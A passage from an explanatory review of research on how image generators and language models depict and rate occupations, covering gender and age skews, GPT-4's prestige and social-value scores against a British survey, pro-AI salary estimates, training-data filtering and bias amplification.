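An older benchmark, *DALL-Eval* (2022), compared the average skin tones of people drawn in different occupations by three early models, using a ten-point scale. The averages for accountants (5.0 to 5.1) and clerks (5.0) were almost the same. The models drew architects with slightly darker skin on average than builders, the reverse of what we would expect if they gave lighter skin to higher-status workers. But the averages for these jobs were all between 5.0 and 5.4, and if the measurement pulls most faces towards the middle of the scale, it would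 hide real differences.

### Age

In occupational pictures from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, women looked younger and smiled more, while men looked older and had more neutral or angry expressions, according to *Bias in Generative AI* (2024). The largest study of this age gap, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), analysed nearly 1.4 million existing images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. It is evidence about the kind of material that image models learn from, not about what they draw.

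Official statistics record age but not smiling, so the ages shown in images can be compared with those of real workers. Guilbeault and colleagues found no clear difference between the ages of women and men in the US workforce since 2009, yet women looked younger than men in every set of images the team examined. In Google Images results for jobs and other social roles, the gap was about a third of an age band (the bands include 25–34 and 35–54).

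The age gap is only slightly larger for occupations with higher status and earnings, although the abstract calls it "starkest" for them. The size of the gap correlated with a job's status at 0.08 when a US sample rated the jobs, and at 0.11 with an existing prestige measure. Its correlation with earnings was also 0.11. Status and pay therefore each account for only about 1% of the variation in the gap between jobs, so the gap is better described as a general feature of online pictures than as a mark of prestigious work.

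The comparison by industry is more relevant to offices. Guilbeault and colleagues used five broad groups because no census data give age and gender together for single occupations. In sales, management and natural resources, the age gap between men and women was larger in Google Images than in any census year. Women in sales were older than men in every census year examined, but younger in the images. The five groups appear to be the standard official ones, in which "sales" also includes office staff and "management" also includes professionals such as accountants. If so, the images make women look too young in office, sales and finance work, though the data can't distinguish between single occupations such as receptionist and estate agent.

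Guilbeault and colleagues also tested ChatGPT in June 2024, using the model GPT-4o mini. They had it write 39,560 résumés for 54 occupations in science, technology and the arts. For 34,560 of the résumés, the prompt gave the applicant one of 32 names, 16 women's and 16 men's, which the researchers had matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The other prompts gave no name.

On average, the women in the named résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When ChatGPT chose the applicant's name and gender itself, the age gap was 1.3 years, so the result doesn't depend on the particular names.

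ChatGPT then scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and age helped men more than women. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

The gender difference was also small. Each additional year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, which adds up to 1.2 points over 30 years. A gap of that size could still change the order of candidates if an employer ranked many similar résumés.

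ChatGPT had written each résumé separately, so they differed in more than name and age. An older man's résumé may have scored well because it listed better jobs. To test whether ChatGPT would score the same career differently for a man and a woman, researchers would have to give it résumés that differ only in the name.

Generated images don't consistently use older faces to mark high status. *A Friendly Face* (2023) tested Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E with adjectives instead of jobs. All three mostly drew young-looking people, and DALL-E drew younger people for words expressing power and confidence than for their opposites. An older face may still suggest seniority in a picture of an executive.

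### Smiles, tilted heads and the size of the face

Psychologists have linked several features of portraits to how dominant or competent a person seems. For example, people tend to judge unsmiling faces as more dominant, and a person can seem more competent when their face fills more of the picture. Weinmann and colleagues measured three such features in 768 portraits they generated in March and April 2025 with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. Half the portraits were generated from prompts containing the word "man" and half from prompts containing "woman", and no prompt mentioned a job.

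| Feature | Men | Women | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture filled by the face | 13% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Sideways tilt of the head | 5.6° | 7.7° | 0.35 |
| Curve of the lips in a smile | 14.0° | 16.6° | about 0.8 |

The figure of 0.8 comes from the averages and spreads that Weinmann and colleagues report. By their own measure of effect size, gender accounts for 18% of the variation in smile intensity. They had planned to count smiles, but every DALL·E portrait showed a smile and almost no Midjourney portrait did, so they measured smile intensity instead and left Midjourney out.

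The results differed widely between generators, which the averages don't show. Stable Diffusion made men's and women's faces equally prominent, and Midjourney tilted their heads about equally. Only DALL·E showed a clear gender difference in all three features. A company that switched generators could therefore remove one of these differences from its pictures and add another.

The Finnish audit by Leppälampi and colleagues, which did use jobs, found that 73% of the 192 women in its pictures were smiling, compared with 30% of the 410 men. Some of this gap may come from the jobs. DALL·E 3 drew women mainly in occupations done by women, and a nurse greeting a patient may smile more than a welder at work, whatever their gender. The portraits that Weinmann and colleagues studied avoid this problem because they involved no jobs, but they can't show how the models depict workers. Comparing men and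 women in the same job would show this without mixing the effects of gender and occupation.

Neither study shows that generators exaggerate a real difference. Women also smile more than men in yearbook photographs and online profile pictures, so the models may be copying a convention of photography. Testing for exaggeration would require comparing the generated images with a matching set of real photographs of workers.

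The wording of a request can affect both how people look and who appears. Weinmann and colleagues also requested portraits without job titles, and women made up 73% of the people drawn for "a person" and 71% for "a warm person", but only 23% for "a competent person". Stable Diffusion drew no women in 64 attempts at "a competent person". The researchers did not add "competent" to a job title, so it's unclear whether asking for "a competent receptionist" would produce more men.

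### Receptionists, secretaries and clerks

We might expect generators to portray clerical and junior office jobs as female, and finance and management as male. Models do associate clerical work with women, but the figures don't show that they exaggerate women's real majority in it.

Girrbach and colleagues generated images of people in occupations and in 14 office-related places. For most of the places, the images showed mostly men. Reception areas and call centres had comparatively high shares of women, which fits the US workforce, where women are 89% of receptionists and 65% of customer service representatives. But a prompt for a person at a reception desk may produce a visitor, so these results aren't direct evidence of how receptionists are shown.

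In their occupation results, none of the five job groups with the highest shares of women was clerical, and the lowest share among those five was 84%. A clerical group made up almost entirely of women would have been on that list. This is weak evidence against strong exaggeration, because software grouped the jobs and may have split the clerical ones across several groups.

Gupta and Brown tested receptionists but don't list them among the six female-dominated jobs whose workers were drawn mostly as men. Receptionists were among the least racially varied workers, with 67% appearing White, compared with 59% of the people in all the pictures.

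Exaggeration is particularly hard to detect for receptionists because 89% of real receptionists are women. A model would have to draw about 96 women in 100 pictures before the difference was clearly more than chance. Labelling errors add to the difficulty. If a model drew only women as receptionists, FairFace would label just 88% of them as women, and the model would seem to match the workforce almost perfectly. A person would need to label the pictures to reveal the problem.

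Language models also associate clerical work with women, as OLMo 3's stories about secretaries showed. The odds of a character being a woman were eight times as high for secretaries as for artists, but this doesn't prove that the model exaggerates real gender differences between jobs, because the odds of a worker being a woman are nine times as high in a job that is 90% women as in an evenly split one.

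### Cashiers, salespeople and estate agents

There is less evidence on sales jobs. Cashier and politician were among the few jobs in which Kapwing's videos didn't under-represent women. The cashier result fits the idea that generators tend to show women in junior jobs, but the politician result doesn't, and one sales job is not enough to establish a pattern.

On average, 55% of the people Girrbach and colleagues generated in shops and similar places were women. In 14 of these places, at least one of their five models generated 60% or more women. Nine of the 14 were related to fashion, beauty or luxury, such as clothing and jewellery shops. In places related to cars, only about 7% of the people were women.

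Many of the people in the shops may be customers, but the contrast still suggests that a generated salesperson's gender could depend heavily on what the person is selling. An audit that used only the prompt "a salesperson" would miss this, and its result might reflect whichever product the model happened to draw.

Naik and Nushi found that at least 98% of the telemarketers in images from the first version of Stable Diffusion looked between 18 and 40. The same was true of computer programmers and electricians, so the model seems to have generated young faces in general, rather than specifically associating telemarketing with junior work.

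Estate agents are a clear gap in the evidence. The official list of occupations that Girrbach and colleagues used includes estate agents, cashiers and accountants, but the published breakdown concentrates on the most female and most male groups of jobs. Publishing the share of women for each of the 575 occupations would fill much of this gap and require no new images.

### Finance and senior management

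The best figures for a finance job come from hospitals. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compares pictures of four kinds of executive with the people who hold those posts in US hospitals. Each percentage for a generator describes 100 pictures:

| Post | Women in real hospitals | Women drawn by DALL-E | Women drawn by Midjourney | Women drawn by Imagen |
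|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief financial officer | 35% | 0% | 16% | 58% |
| Chief executive | 27% | 0% | 4% | 32% |
| Chief medical officer | 14% | 0% | 9% | 47% |
| Chief nursing officer | 91% | 54% | 93% | 62% |

DALL-E and Midjourney skewed their images of the finance post towards men, while Imagen skewed its images towards women. The nursing post helps explain the difference because it shows how each generator depicts a senior job held mostly by women.

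DALL-E also drew far too many men as chief nursing officers, so a general shift towards men explains much of its result for finance, though it doesn't seem to explain all of it. Judging by the nursing figures, DALL-E multiplied the odds of drawing a man by about eight. The same shift from the real hospital figures would leave about six women among 100 chief financial officers and four among 100 chief executives, but DALL-E drew no women in either role.

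Midjourney's result is closer to an exaggeration of the gender differences between posts than to a uniform shift towards men. If it had shifted every post towards men as strongly as it shifted chief financial officers, women would have been about 77% of its chief nursing officers, but they were 93%, close to the real share. Imagen reduced the differences, drawing too many women in the three posts held mostly by men and too few in the nursing post.

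So image generators do not all depict finance in the same way. These results also cover only one senior post in one industry, the chief financial officer of a hospital. Because that person is a top manager, the images may reflect how generators depict executives more than how they depict people who work with money.

For executives in general, other audits found a bias in the same direction as the audits of DALL-E and Midjourney. Kapwing's videos and three of the five image models that Sufian and colleagues tested also greatly underrepresented women as chief executives. The expectation that image generators overrepresent men in top management is therefore fairly well supported, although Imagen is an exception.

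The evidence doesn't support extending that finding to accountants, analysts and middle managers. Girrbach and colleagues write in their abstract that image models "underrepresent women in financial-related activities", and women were only 24% of the people in their "money-making" group. But that group includes prompts such as worrying about money and time, which have little to do with a career in finance. Women were 34% of the people in the group for ordinary work activities, and 41% for job interviews. This suggests a broad association between men and paid work, not necessarily one specific to finance.

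The pattern in text from language models differs from the one in pictures. In the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected from four models, women were most over-represented in high-status professions. The profiles also marked status through pay. All four models ranked occupations by salary in roughly the right order (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.80), but they gave chief executives and other workers in high-prestige jobs much higher salaries than the official medians.

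## Do language models overrate or underrate the social value of jobs?

Pay is a poor guide to how useful people think a job is, so researchers have also asked a language model to score occupations directly. Gmyrek and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with a survey of the British public. GPT-4's scores for social value were about 15 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, but GPT-4 and the public ranked the jobs in nearly the same order. GPT-4 was badly wrong about public opinion of some jobs. For example, it greatly overrated chatbot trainers. It also underrated lifeguards relative to other jobs, which is hard to see in the raw scores because GPT-4's scores were higher overall.

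The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, released the study as a working paper in 2024, and Gmyrek and colleagues published it in the *British Journal of Industrial Relations* in 2025.

### How the comparison worked

The researchers drew up 580 titles for 576 occupations and four other roles: student, retiree, homemaker and unemployed. They first asked UK residents to describe what each worker does, and replaced any title that too many people got wrong.

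In March 2022 they surveyed 2,429 UK residents through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. The sample matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Of these participants, 1,219 rated the prestige of the jobs and the other 1,210 rated the jobs' social value. Everyone used a slider from 0 to 100, and the survey didn't define either term.

Each person rated about 245 titles in a median time of 19 minutes, or less than five seconds per title. A single rating is therefore rough, but each title's average is based on about 300 ratings or more. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, an average of 300 ratings would have a margin of error of about 3 points. Chance can't explain the larger gaps between the public's ratings and GPT-4's.

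In June 2023, the researchers gave GPT-4 the same job titles, one at a time. They prompted it to answer as a survey respondent representative of the average UK resident, taking into account the country's social and demographic diversity. They repeated the whole list 50 times for each measure, for a total of 58,000 scores.

When GPT-4 scored the same job 50 times, its scores varied far less than people's do, often alternating between a few numbers. The standard deviation of its prestige scores for a job was never more than 8.9 points. This consistency is reasonable because the prompt asked for an average opinion every time, but it means the repeated scores can't show how much the public disagrees about a job.

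Because of the prompt, the scores are GPT-4's predictions of British public opinion. When users asked for its own opinions, it tended to reply that it had none. The study wouldn't detect whether a chatbot that could predict public opinion perfectly still praised every career a student asked about.

### GPT-4's scores were higher

Averaged over all 580 titles, GPT-4 was too generous on both measures, and more so on social value:

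| | Public | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | 45.9 | 54.1 | +8.2 |
| Social value | 48.9 | 63.5 | +14.6 |

Part of this difference may come from how the researchers asked for ratings. People saw ten titles on each page, drawn from across the range of occupations, so they could compare low-status jobs with high-status ones before moving the slider. GPT-4 saw each title alone. Most jobs do some good, and with nothing to compare them to, a score in the sixties may seem moderate. Giving GPT-4 the same pages of ten titles would test this explanation.

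Language models sometimes give lower ratings than people do. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) had newer models rate how acceptable AI-written work would be in a workplace. Of 33 model set-ups, 29 gave lower average scores than people with experience in the relevant occupation. A set-up using Claude Opus 4.7 was 3.2 points lower on a nine-point scale. These ratings are of pieces of work, not the social value of jobs, but they are a reason not to assume that today's models would repeat GPT-4's 15-point excess.

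### The order was mostly right

Across all the titles, GPT-4's averages correlated with the public's at 0.92 for prestige and 0.89 for social value. A correlation of 1 would mean that shifting and stretching the scale could turn GPT-4's scores into the public's. The public's scores account for about 85% of the variation in GPT-4's prestige scores and 79% in its social-value scores.

GPT-4 and the public largely agreed on the most and least valued work. Both gave ambulance paramedics the highest social value, and both ranked cardiologists and general practitioners in the top five for prestige and for social value. Both put illegal and stigmatised occupations, such as online scammer and human trafficker, at the bottom. One difference near the top was that GPT-4 ranked robotics engineers among the five most prestigious occupations, while the public did not.

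GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised these survey results, because the full set of scores appeared in *Occupational Prestige and Occupational Social Value in the United Kingdom* (2024) after the researchers had collected GPT-4's answers. Gmyrek and colleagues point out that it may well have learned from older prestige surveys. But GPT-4 did almost as well on social value as on prestige, even though there is much less research on social value, which suggests that it wasn't just repeating published scales. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two measures overlap. Doctors, for example, score highly on both, so a model that had learned only about prestige would still get part of the social-value ranking right.

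A correlation over such a wide range of jobs also makes the task look easier than it often is. Almost anyone could predict that the public values cardiologists more than scammers. Ranking jobs within one broad category is harder, and GPT-4's results there were less even:

| Category | Correlation, prestige | Correlation, social value |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 0.89 | 0.93 |
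| Service and sales workers | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Clerical support workers | 0.68 | 0.72 |

For clerical workers, the public's scores account for only about half of the variation in GPT-4's. The only other correlation below 0.80 was for the social value of plant and machine operators (0.75). The highest correlation, 0.99 for the prestige of armed forces occupations, means little because that category has only three job titles.

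GPT-4's errors may be no larger for clerical jobs than for other jobs, despite the low clerical figures. If the public gives most office jobs similar scores, errors of a few points are enough to scramble their order and lower the correlation. The same errors would have little effect on the correlation for professional jobs if their scores were further apart. Comparing the average error in points for each category would show whether GPT-4 predicts public opinion of clerical work less accurately.

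GPT-4 can also misplace many jobs even when its scores correlate highly with the public's. Gmyrek and colleagues flagged a job when GPT-4's standardised score differed from the public's by more than half a standard deviation. They flagged 110 titles on prestige (19% of the list) and 132 on social value (23%). With correlations of about 0.9, we would expect roughly one job in five to be this far out of place, so these counts aren't evidence of an additional problem.

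### Lifeguards, charity collectors and chatbot trainers

GPT-4 considerably underrated lifeguards relative to other jobs, although its average score for their social value (69.99) was almost the same as the public's (69.21). GPT-4 gave high scores to nearly every job, so its score for lifeguards was only 6.5 points above its average for all jobs, while the public's was 20.3 points above theirs.

Standardising the scores deals with this problem. For each job, the researcher calculates

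z = (score − average score of all jobs) / standard deviation of all jobs' scores

separately for GPT-4 and for the public. The result is the job's distance from the average job, measured in standard deviations. A simpler calculation, which leaves the scores in points, subtracts the general difference of 14.6 from the gap for each job:

| Job | Public | GPT-4 | Raw gap | Gap after subtracting 14.6 |
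|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity collector | 44.5 | 78.2 | +33.7 | +19.1 |
| Chatbot conversation trainer | 28.9 | 60.5 | +31.6 | +17.0 |
| General practitioner | 83.6 | 91.5 | +7.9 | −6.7 |
| Lifeguard | 69.2 | 70.0 | +0.8 | −13.8 |
| Online scammer | 3.9 | 0.0 | −3.9 | −18.5 |

Which column matters depends on how someone uses the model. A student who asks about a single job gets something like the raw score, and could overestimate how much the public values that job. The last column is more relevant to a student comparing several careers, who needs them ranked in the right order.

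GPT-4 overrated the chatbot trainer either way, placing the job close to its average rating, while the public placed it 20 points below theirs. GPT-4 also overrated the social value of six other jobs by more than one standard deviation: email marketer, data miner, chatbot operator, online video creator, tattooist and charity collector. Most of these are digital jobs, and Gmyrek and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to overrate marketing and sales work in general.

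GPT-4 may have seen little text about public opinion of digital jobs. *Mapping the Prestige and Social Value of Occupations in the Digital Economy*, which covers 76 such jobs in the UK, calls the public's perceptions of them "uncharted territory". Unfamiliarity could also lower the public's scores. People may know what a chatbot trainer does without ever having considered whether the job is useful, and then have less than five seconds to decide.

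GPT-4 underrated a stranger mixture of jobs. Those whose social value it underrated most included firefighters, lifeguards, smugglers, organised crime bosses, television assemblers, rickshaw drivers, hunter-gatherers and unemployed people. Some titles appear because the list of jobs follows an international classification. Few British respondents can have a settled view of firewood collectors, so errors about such jobs matter less than errors about firefighters.

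GPT-4 underestimated the prestige of several jobs, including ship's captain, assassin, lifeguard and organised crime boss. Gmyrek and colleagues describe the lifeguard as the only job that GPT-4 underestimated on both measures, but their lists show that it also underestimated the crime boss on both.

They suggest that GPT-4 places too much weight on formal requirements and too little on a job's social role. This is consistent with its prestige score for lifeguards, which was 12 points below the public's even before standardising. In its written justification, GPT-4 noted that lifeguards don't typically need advanced degrees and that the work is often seasonal. But the theory doesn't explain why GPT-4 underrated ship's captains, who need extensive qualifications, or overrated charity collectors, who need none.

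GPT-4 made a different kind of mistake with charity collectors. Its text mentioned that some people feel pressured by requests for money in the street, which is probably one reason the public gave the job a low score. This had little effect on GPT-4's own score for social value, which was 85 in that round.

### Does GPT-4 amplify public opinion?

Public opinion is the baseline for social value, so a model that amplifies it would rate admired jobs further above average than the public does, and despised jobs further below.

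Rating jobs higher on average isn't amplification in this sense. Adding 15 points to every job's rating would leave the differences between jobs unchanged, much as a uniform shift towards women does in stories about workers. GPT-4's errors in ranking jobs don't fit the term well either. The public rated chatbot trainers far below average and lifeguards far above it, while GPT-4 placed both closer to the middle. It placed charity collectors well above average, though the public rated them slightly below.

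Exaggerated contrast is a question about spread, and here GPT-4's results differ between the top and the bottom of the scale:

| Social value | Public | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General practitioner: points above the average job | 34.7 | 28.0 |
| Online scammer: points below the average job | 45.0 | 63.5 |

GPT-4's ratings showed a smaller gap between doctors and the average job, and a larger gap between the average job and crime. Its prestige ratings followed the same pattern, although the gap at the top was only one or two points smaller.

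Averaging partly explains even the wider gap at the bottom. GPT-4 gave scammers 0 every time, but a survey average can be 0 only if every respondent chooses 0. If 19 people in 20 gave scammers 0 and the other gave them 80, the average would be 4, which is about what the survey found. GPT-4's 0 may therefore be close to a typical person's rating.

For the hundreds of ordinary jobs in between, a fitted line would give the answer:

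GPT-4's score = a + b × public's score

As with generated pictures, a slope b above 1 would mean exaggerated contrast. The slope depends on the correlation r and on how widely each set of scores is spread:

b = r × (standard deviation of GPT-4's scores / standard deviation of the public's scores)

Gmyrek and colleagues standardised the scores before comparing them, which sets both standard deviations to 1. The slope then equals the correlation, so it can't show exaggeration. Fitting the line to the original 580 pairs of averages would take minutes and require no new data.

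They call GPT-4 an "amplifier" of opinions about occupations because they worry that a system with so many users could spread the majority's view of jobs and weaken other views. This could happen even if every score matched the survey exactly.

### Whose opinions did GPT-4 match?

The researchers also compared GPT-4's prestige scores with those of 12 groups of respondents, defined by age, gender and whether they were white. They used the 130 occupations that everyone in the survey had rated. GPT-4's scores agreed most with those of white men and women aged 25 or over, and least with those of non-white men of all ages and non-white women aged 55 or over.

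Group size may explain some of this difference. About 77% of the respondents were white, so only around 280 non-white people rated prestige, divided among six groups. The older groups may have had only a few dozen people each. Averages from small groups are noisy, which lowers their agreement with even a good prediction. A fairer test would measure how well one random half of each group predicts the other half, then judge GPT-4 against that figure.

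However, there seems to be a real difference of opinion. Gmyrek and colleagues compared white women aged 55 or over with non-white men of the same age. The men gave lower scores than the women did to all of the women's 20 highest-rated jobs except geologist, and higher scores to all of the women's 20 lowest-rated jobs. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because jobs chosen for one group's extreme scores will usually get less extreme scores from another group.

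Most of the jobs that the women rated clearly higher than the men did were professional or managerial, while those the men rated clearly higher were mainly machine operation, service, sales, technical and elementary work. Only 20% of these men were born in the UK, and the researchers suggest that the men gave more credit to jobs that migrants often do.

Asking GPT-4 to answer as a non-white man aged 55 or over barely improved its match with those men's scores. The share of variation in the men's scores that GPT-4's scores could explain rose by only 0.01. GPT-4's written justifications always mentioned the group's characteristics but gave no credible account of why these men might see jobs differently.

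The researchers think that GPT-4's training text probably contains too little about how ethnic minorities in Britain see different occupations. If so, naming the group in a prompt can't supply the missing information. The noise in a small group's averages could also hide a modest improvement. In either case, describing a minority to GPT-4 isn't a reliable way to find out what that minority thinks of different jobs.

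These tests covered prestige only. Nobody knows whether GPT-4's social-value scores match the same people best.

### Scales and reasons from newer models

All the GPT-4 scores date from 2023. A second set of prestige scores from November that year nearly matched the first, so the results were stable for a few months, but GPT-4 is now several generations old. No published study seems to have repeated the British comparison with a current model. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) had five newer models answer questions about values as if they were workers in 234 occupations, but didn't ask how valuable the occupations were.

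If the study were repeated with a current model, high agreement could reflect memorization, because the British survey scores have been public since 2024 and the model may have seen them in training. The original study mostly avoided this problem. A new survey, or job titles that aren't in the published index, would reduce the risk.

Researchers have also tried using language models to build occupational prestige scales, which sociologists normally get from surveys. In *Developing an occupational prestige scale using Large Language Models*, presented at a 2024 workshop, de Vries, Hill and Ruis describe four scales, each capturing a different aspect of prestige. They compared these with existing scales based on human ratings and concluded that commercially available models can produce valid measures, with "some important limitations".

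Sociologists often use prestige scores to compare occupations with one another, and a general excess of eight points does no harm for that purpose. But anyone who needs the scores themselves has to check their level as well as their order. In Lyu and Thompson's study, most of the 33 set-ups agreed with workers reasonably often about which of two pieces of work was better, yet the share of work that the set-ups rated acceptable ranged from 3% to 98%, compared with 61% for the workers.

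Cost isn't a strong argument for replacing survey participants with models either, since the British survey paid each person £2.50, or about £6,000 in total. Gmyrek and colleagues recommend using models to prepare and test surveys rather than to replace them, especially when minority opinions matter.

In *What do Large Language Models 'think' determines occupational prestige?* (2024), a companion project to the prestige scales, researchers had GPT-4o rate the status of common occupations and justify its ratings. Many of its reasons are well established in sociology, such as pay, education, authority over other people and value to society. Its reasons also often included how visible or famous the people in a profession are, which earlier research had largely overlooked.

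That may be a useful suggestion for sociologists, but it isn't evidence that fame affected the ratings. GPT-4o gave its reasons after the scores, so the reasons can't have produced them. The same is true of GPT-4 in the British study, where the prompt required a number on the first line and an explanation below it. To find out what affects a rating, researchers could describe the same job with different levels of pay, training or fame and see which differences change the score. The same experiment on people would show whether fame affects their ratings.

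### Jobs in AI

One of GPT-4's largest errors was in rating chatbot trainers, whose job is to improve systems like GPT-4. This could be a coincidence, but a test of newer models found that they also overestimate how much AI jobs pay.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, took the real pay for each job from applications that US employers filed for skilled-worker visas in the 2024 fiscal year. They compared AI and non-AI job titles with the same occupation code, industry, location and full-time status. For each title, they calculated the percentage error in the model's estimate:

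error = (estimated pay − real pay) / real pay × 100

They then subtracted the average error for non-AI titles from the average error for AI titles. Suppose a model estimates $110,000 for an ordinary job and $120,000 for an AI job, and both pay $100,000. The errors are 10% and 20%, so the model overestimates the AI job by an extra 10 percentage points. This method accounts for the possibility that AI jobs pay more and for a model's tendency to overestimate all salaries.

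| Model | Extra overestimate for AI jobs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.9 points |

These four commercial models averaged 10.3 points, compared with 4.2 for a group of models that anyone can download. None of the models showed the opposite pattern.

The date of the salary data may explain some of the difference. Trabelsi and colleagues tested the models between November 2025 and January 2026, so if AI salaries had risen faster than others since the visa applications were filed, a model with up-to-date salary information would appear to overestimate them. The applications also record a wage, while online discussion of AI pay often includes bonuses and shares. To explain the whole result for the commercial models, these factors would have to add about ten points more to AI jobs than to similar jobs.

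Trabelsi and colleagues also asked the models to list the five best options in several areas of life. The commercial models included AI in 84% of their lists of industries to work in and 99% of their lists of things to study, usually in first place. This is weaker evidence of bias, because AI was growing quickly at the time and a human careers adviser might have recommended it too. The study has no human lists for comparison.

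In a third experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues measured how closely the names of academic fields matched general phrases in the internal representations of 12 downloadable models. On average, "Artificial Intelligence" was the closest match both to positive phrases such as "The leading academic discipline" and to negative ones such as "The most disappointing academic discipline". Rather than simply favouring AI, these models may therefore produce it as their first example of a field whether the context is praise or criticism.

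That could explain why AI appears in so many recommendation lists, but not why the models overestimate AI salaries. A preference for AI wouldn't explain all of GPT-4's errors about social value either, since the model also overrated email marketers, tattooists and charity collectors.

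## Where do the distortions come from?

Distortions can enter when developers collect pictures or text from the web, discard what they consider poor material, train a model on the rest, or tune it towards outputs that people like. They can also come from an image generator's settings, which affect every picture it makes. Few studies have isolated a single stage, so some explanations have much better evidence than others.

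### What the web contains and what developers keep

The web isn't a representative sample of the workforce. Image search results showed slightly too few women in 2013, and online pictures make women look younger relative to men than they are.

The content of training text depends on who writes it. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use to train language models. Of the roughly two million individuals whose job or other social role the study identified, about 1.1 million mentioned a role in arts, design, entertainment, sport or media. Photographers and writers probably describe their own work online far more often than cleaners do.

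Developers then filter this text for "quality". A typical filter scores each page by how closely it resembles a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit, and developers drop many of the low-scoring pages. Lucy and colleagues rebuilt several such filters and removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. A filter modelled on the one for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites and 23% from estate agents' sites. When they instead kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages, they kept 38% of the pages from news correspondents' sites and 34% from historians' sites.

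Pages from people in less prestigious jobs tended to score lower with all five filters of this kind. But the correlations with prestige were only 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounts for about 3% to 5% of the variation in scores between jobs. Pay had a statistically significant relationship with scores from only one filter. The filters seem to respond mainly to topic. One built from news and encyclopedia pages gives higher scores to pages from journalists and historians, regardless of how prestigious those jobs are.

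Lucy and colleagues didn't train a model on the filtered pages, so they can't say whether filtering changes how a model describes or values jobs. Their results also cover only the people who wrote the pages. A newspaper article about cleaners could pass a filter that rejects a cleaner's own website, leaving the training data with an outsider's view of the job. That could distort a model's estimate of the job's social value, but this is a conjecture.

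Filters for captioned pictures may matter more for image generators. Lucy and colleagues cite research by Hong and colleagues, who found that one such filter excluded data from older women and younger men at higher rates. The remaining pictures would then show a wider age gap between men and women than the original web pictures. Generated pictures also show women as younger than men, although this doesn't prove that filtering caused the gap.

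### The bias amplification paradox

A model that learns from skewed pictures should produce skewed pictures, but it is less obvious why its output should be even more skewed. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) investigated this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, using versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures and captions were public.

They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures of each with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For comparison, they sampled 500 training pictures per occupation whose captions named the job. Their measure compares distances from an even split:

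amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

For version 1.4, the average was 12.57 percentage points, which looks like strong amplification of the training data.

Training captions often state a worker's gender, especially when it is unusual for the job. They did so for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics but only 30% of those of male mechanics. For the same reason, the phrase "male nurse" is more common than "female nurse". Researchers deliberately leave gender out of their test prompts, so the prompt "a mechanic" most resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and those captions mostly accompany pictures of men.

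An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a training collection has 1,000 pictures of people in one job, 300 of them women. The captions state gender for 70% of the women and 30% of the men:

| Captions | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| State gender | 210 | 210 | 50% |
| Don't state gender | 90 | 490 | 16% |
| All | 300 | 700 | 30% |

A model that exactly reproduced the gender balance of images whose captions don't mention gender would draw women 16% of the time. It would seem to amplify the imbalance by 14 points if compared with the whole collection, but not at all if compared only with images whose captions resemble the prompt.

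Seshadri and colleagues found that much of the real amplification shrank in the same way:

| Comparison | Apparent amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompt that also don't state gender | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |

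The last figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because about 60% of the captions stated a gender. The model drew the stated gender 98% of the time, so those pictures were almost certain to match the training data. For captions that didn't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Amplification also varied with the test prompt. After both restrictions on captions, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" a worker but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" one, so the way captions are written doesn't explain all of the amplification.

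Caption writers tend to mention a person's gender when it is unusual for the job, which should mainly exaggerate the contrast between jobs. This habit doesn't readily explain why a generator like DALL-E 3 drew too many men even in jobs held mostly by women. The measure also wouldn't show such a shift, because it counts a move towards men in a female-majority job as reduced bias, and the average excludes jobs whose majority gender changed.

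None of this changes the gap between the generated pictures and the labour market. If 40% of real workers in the invented job are women, and women make up 16% of the workers a model draws, the model's share is 24 points too low, whichever captions we compare it with. The correction only shows that the skew was already in the pictures with unmarked captions.

Women appeared in about 25% of the training pictures of engineers, but in only 10% of those whose captions didn't mention gender. The model drew women 10% of the time. Since women are about 15% of American engineers, the training pictures as a whole overrepresented them, while the generated pictures underrepresented them. People who type "an engineer" see that underrepresentation, even though the output matches part of the training data.

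### How guidance exaggerates differences

Diffusion models usually rely on guidance, which pushes a picture closer to the prompt. At each step, the model makes one prediction using the prompt and another using an empty prompt. It then exaggerates the difference between them by a factor called the guidance scale (w). A scale of 1 means no exaggeration. Defaults are higher, at 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2, because guided pictures look better and follow the prompt more closely, though they vary less.

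A simplified calculation shows how guidance can change who appears. Suppose it treats all pictures of women alike and all pictures of men alike. The share of women would then be:

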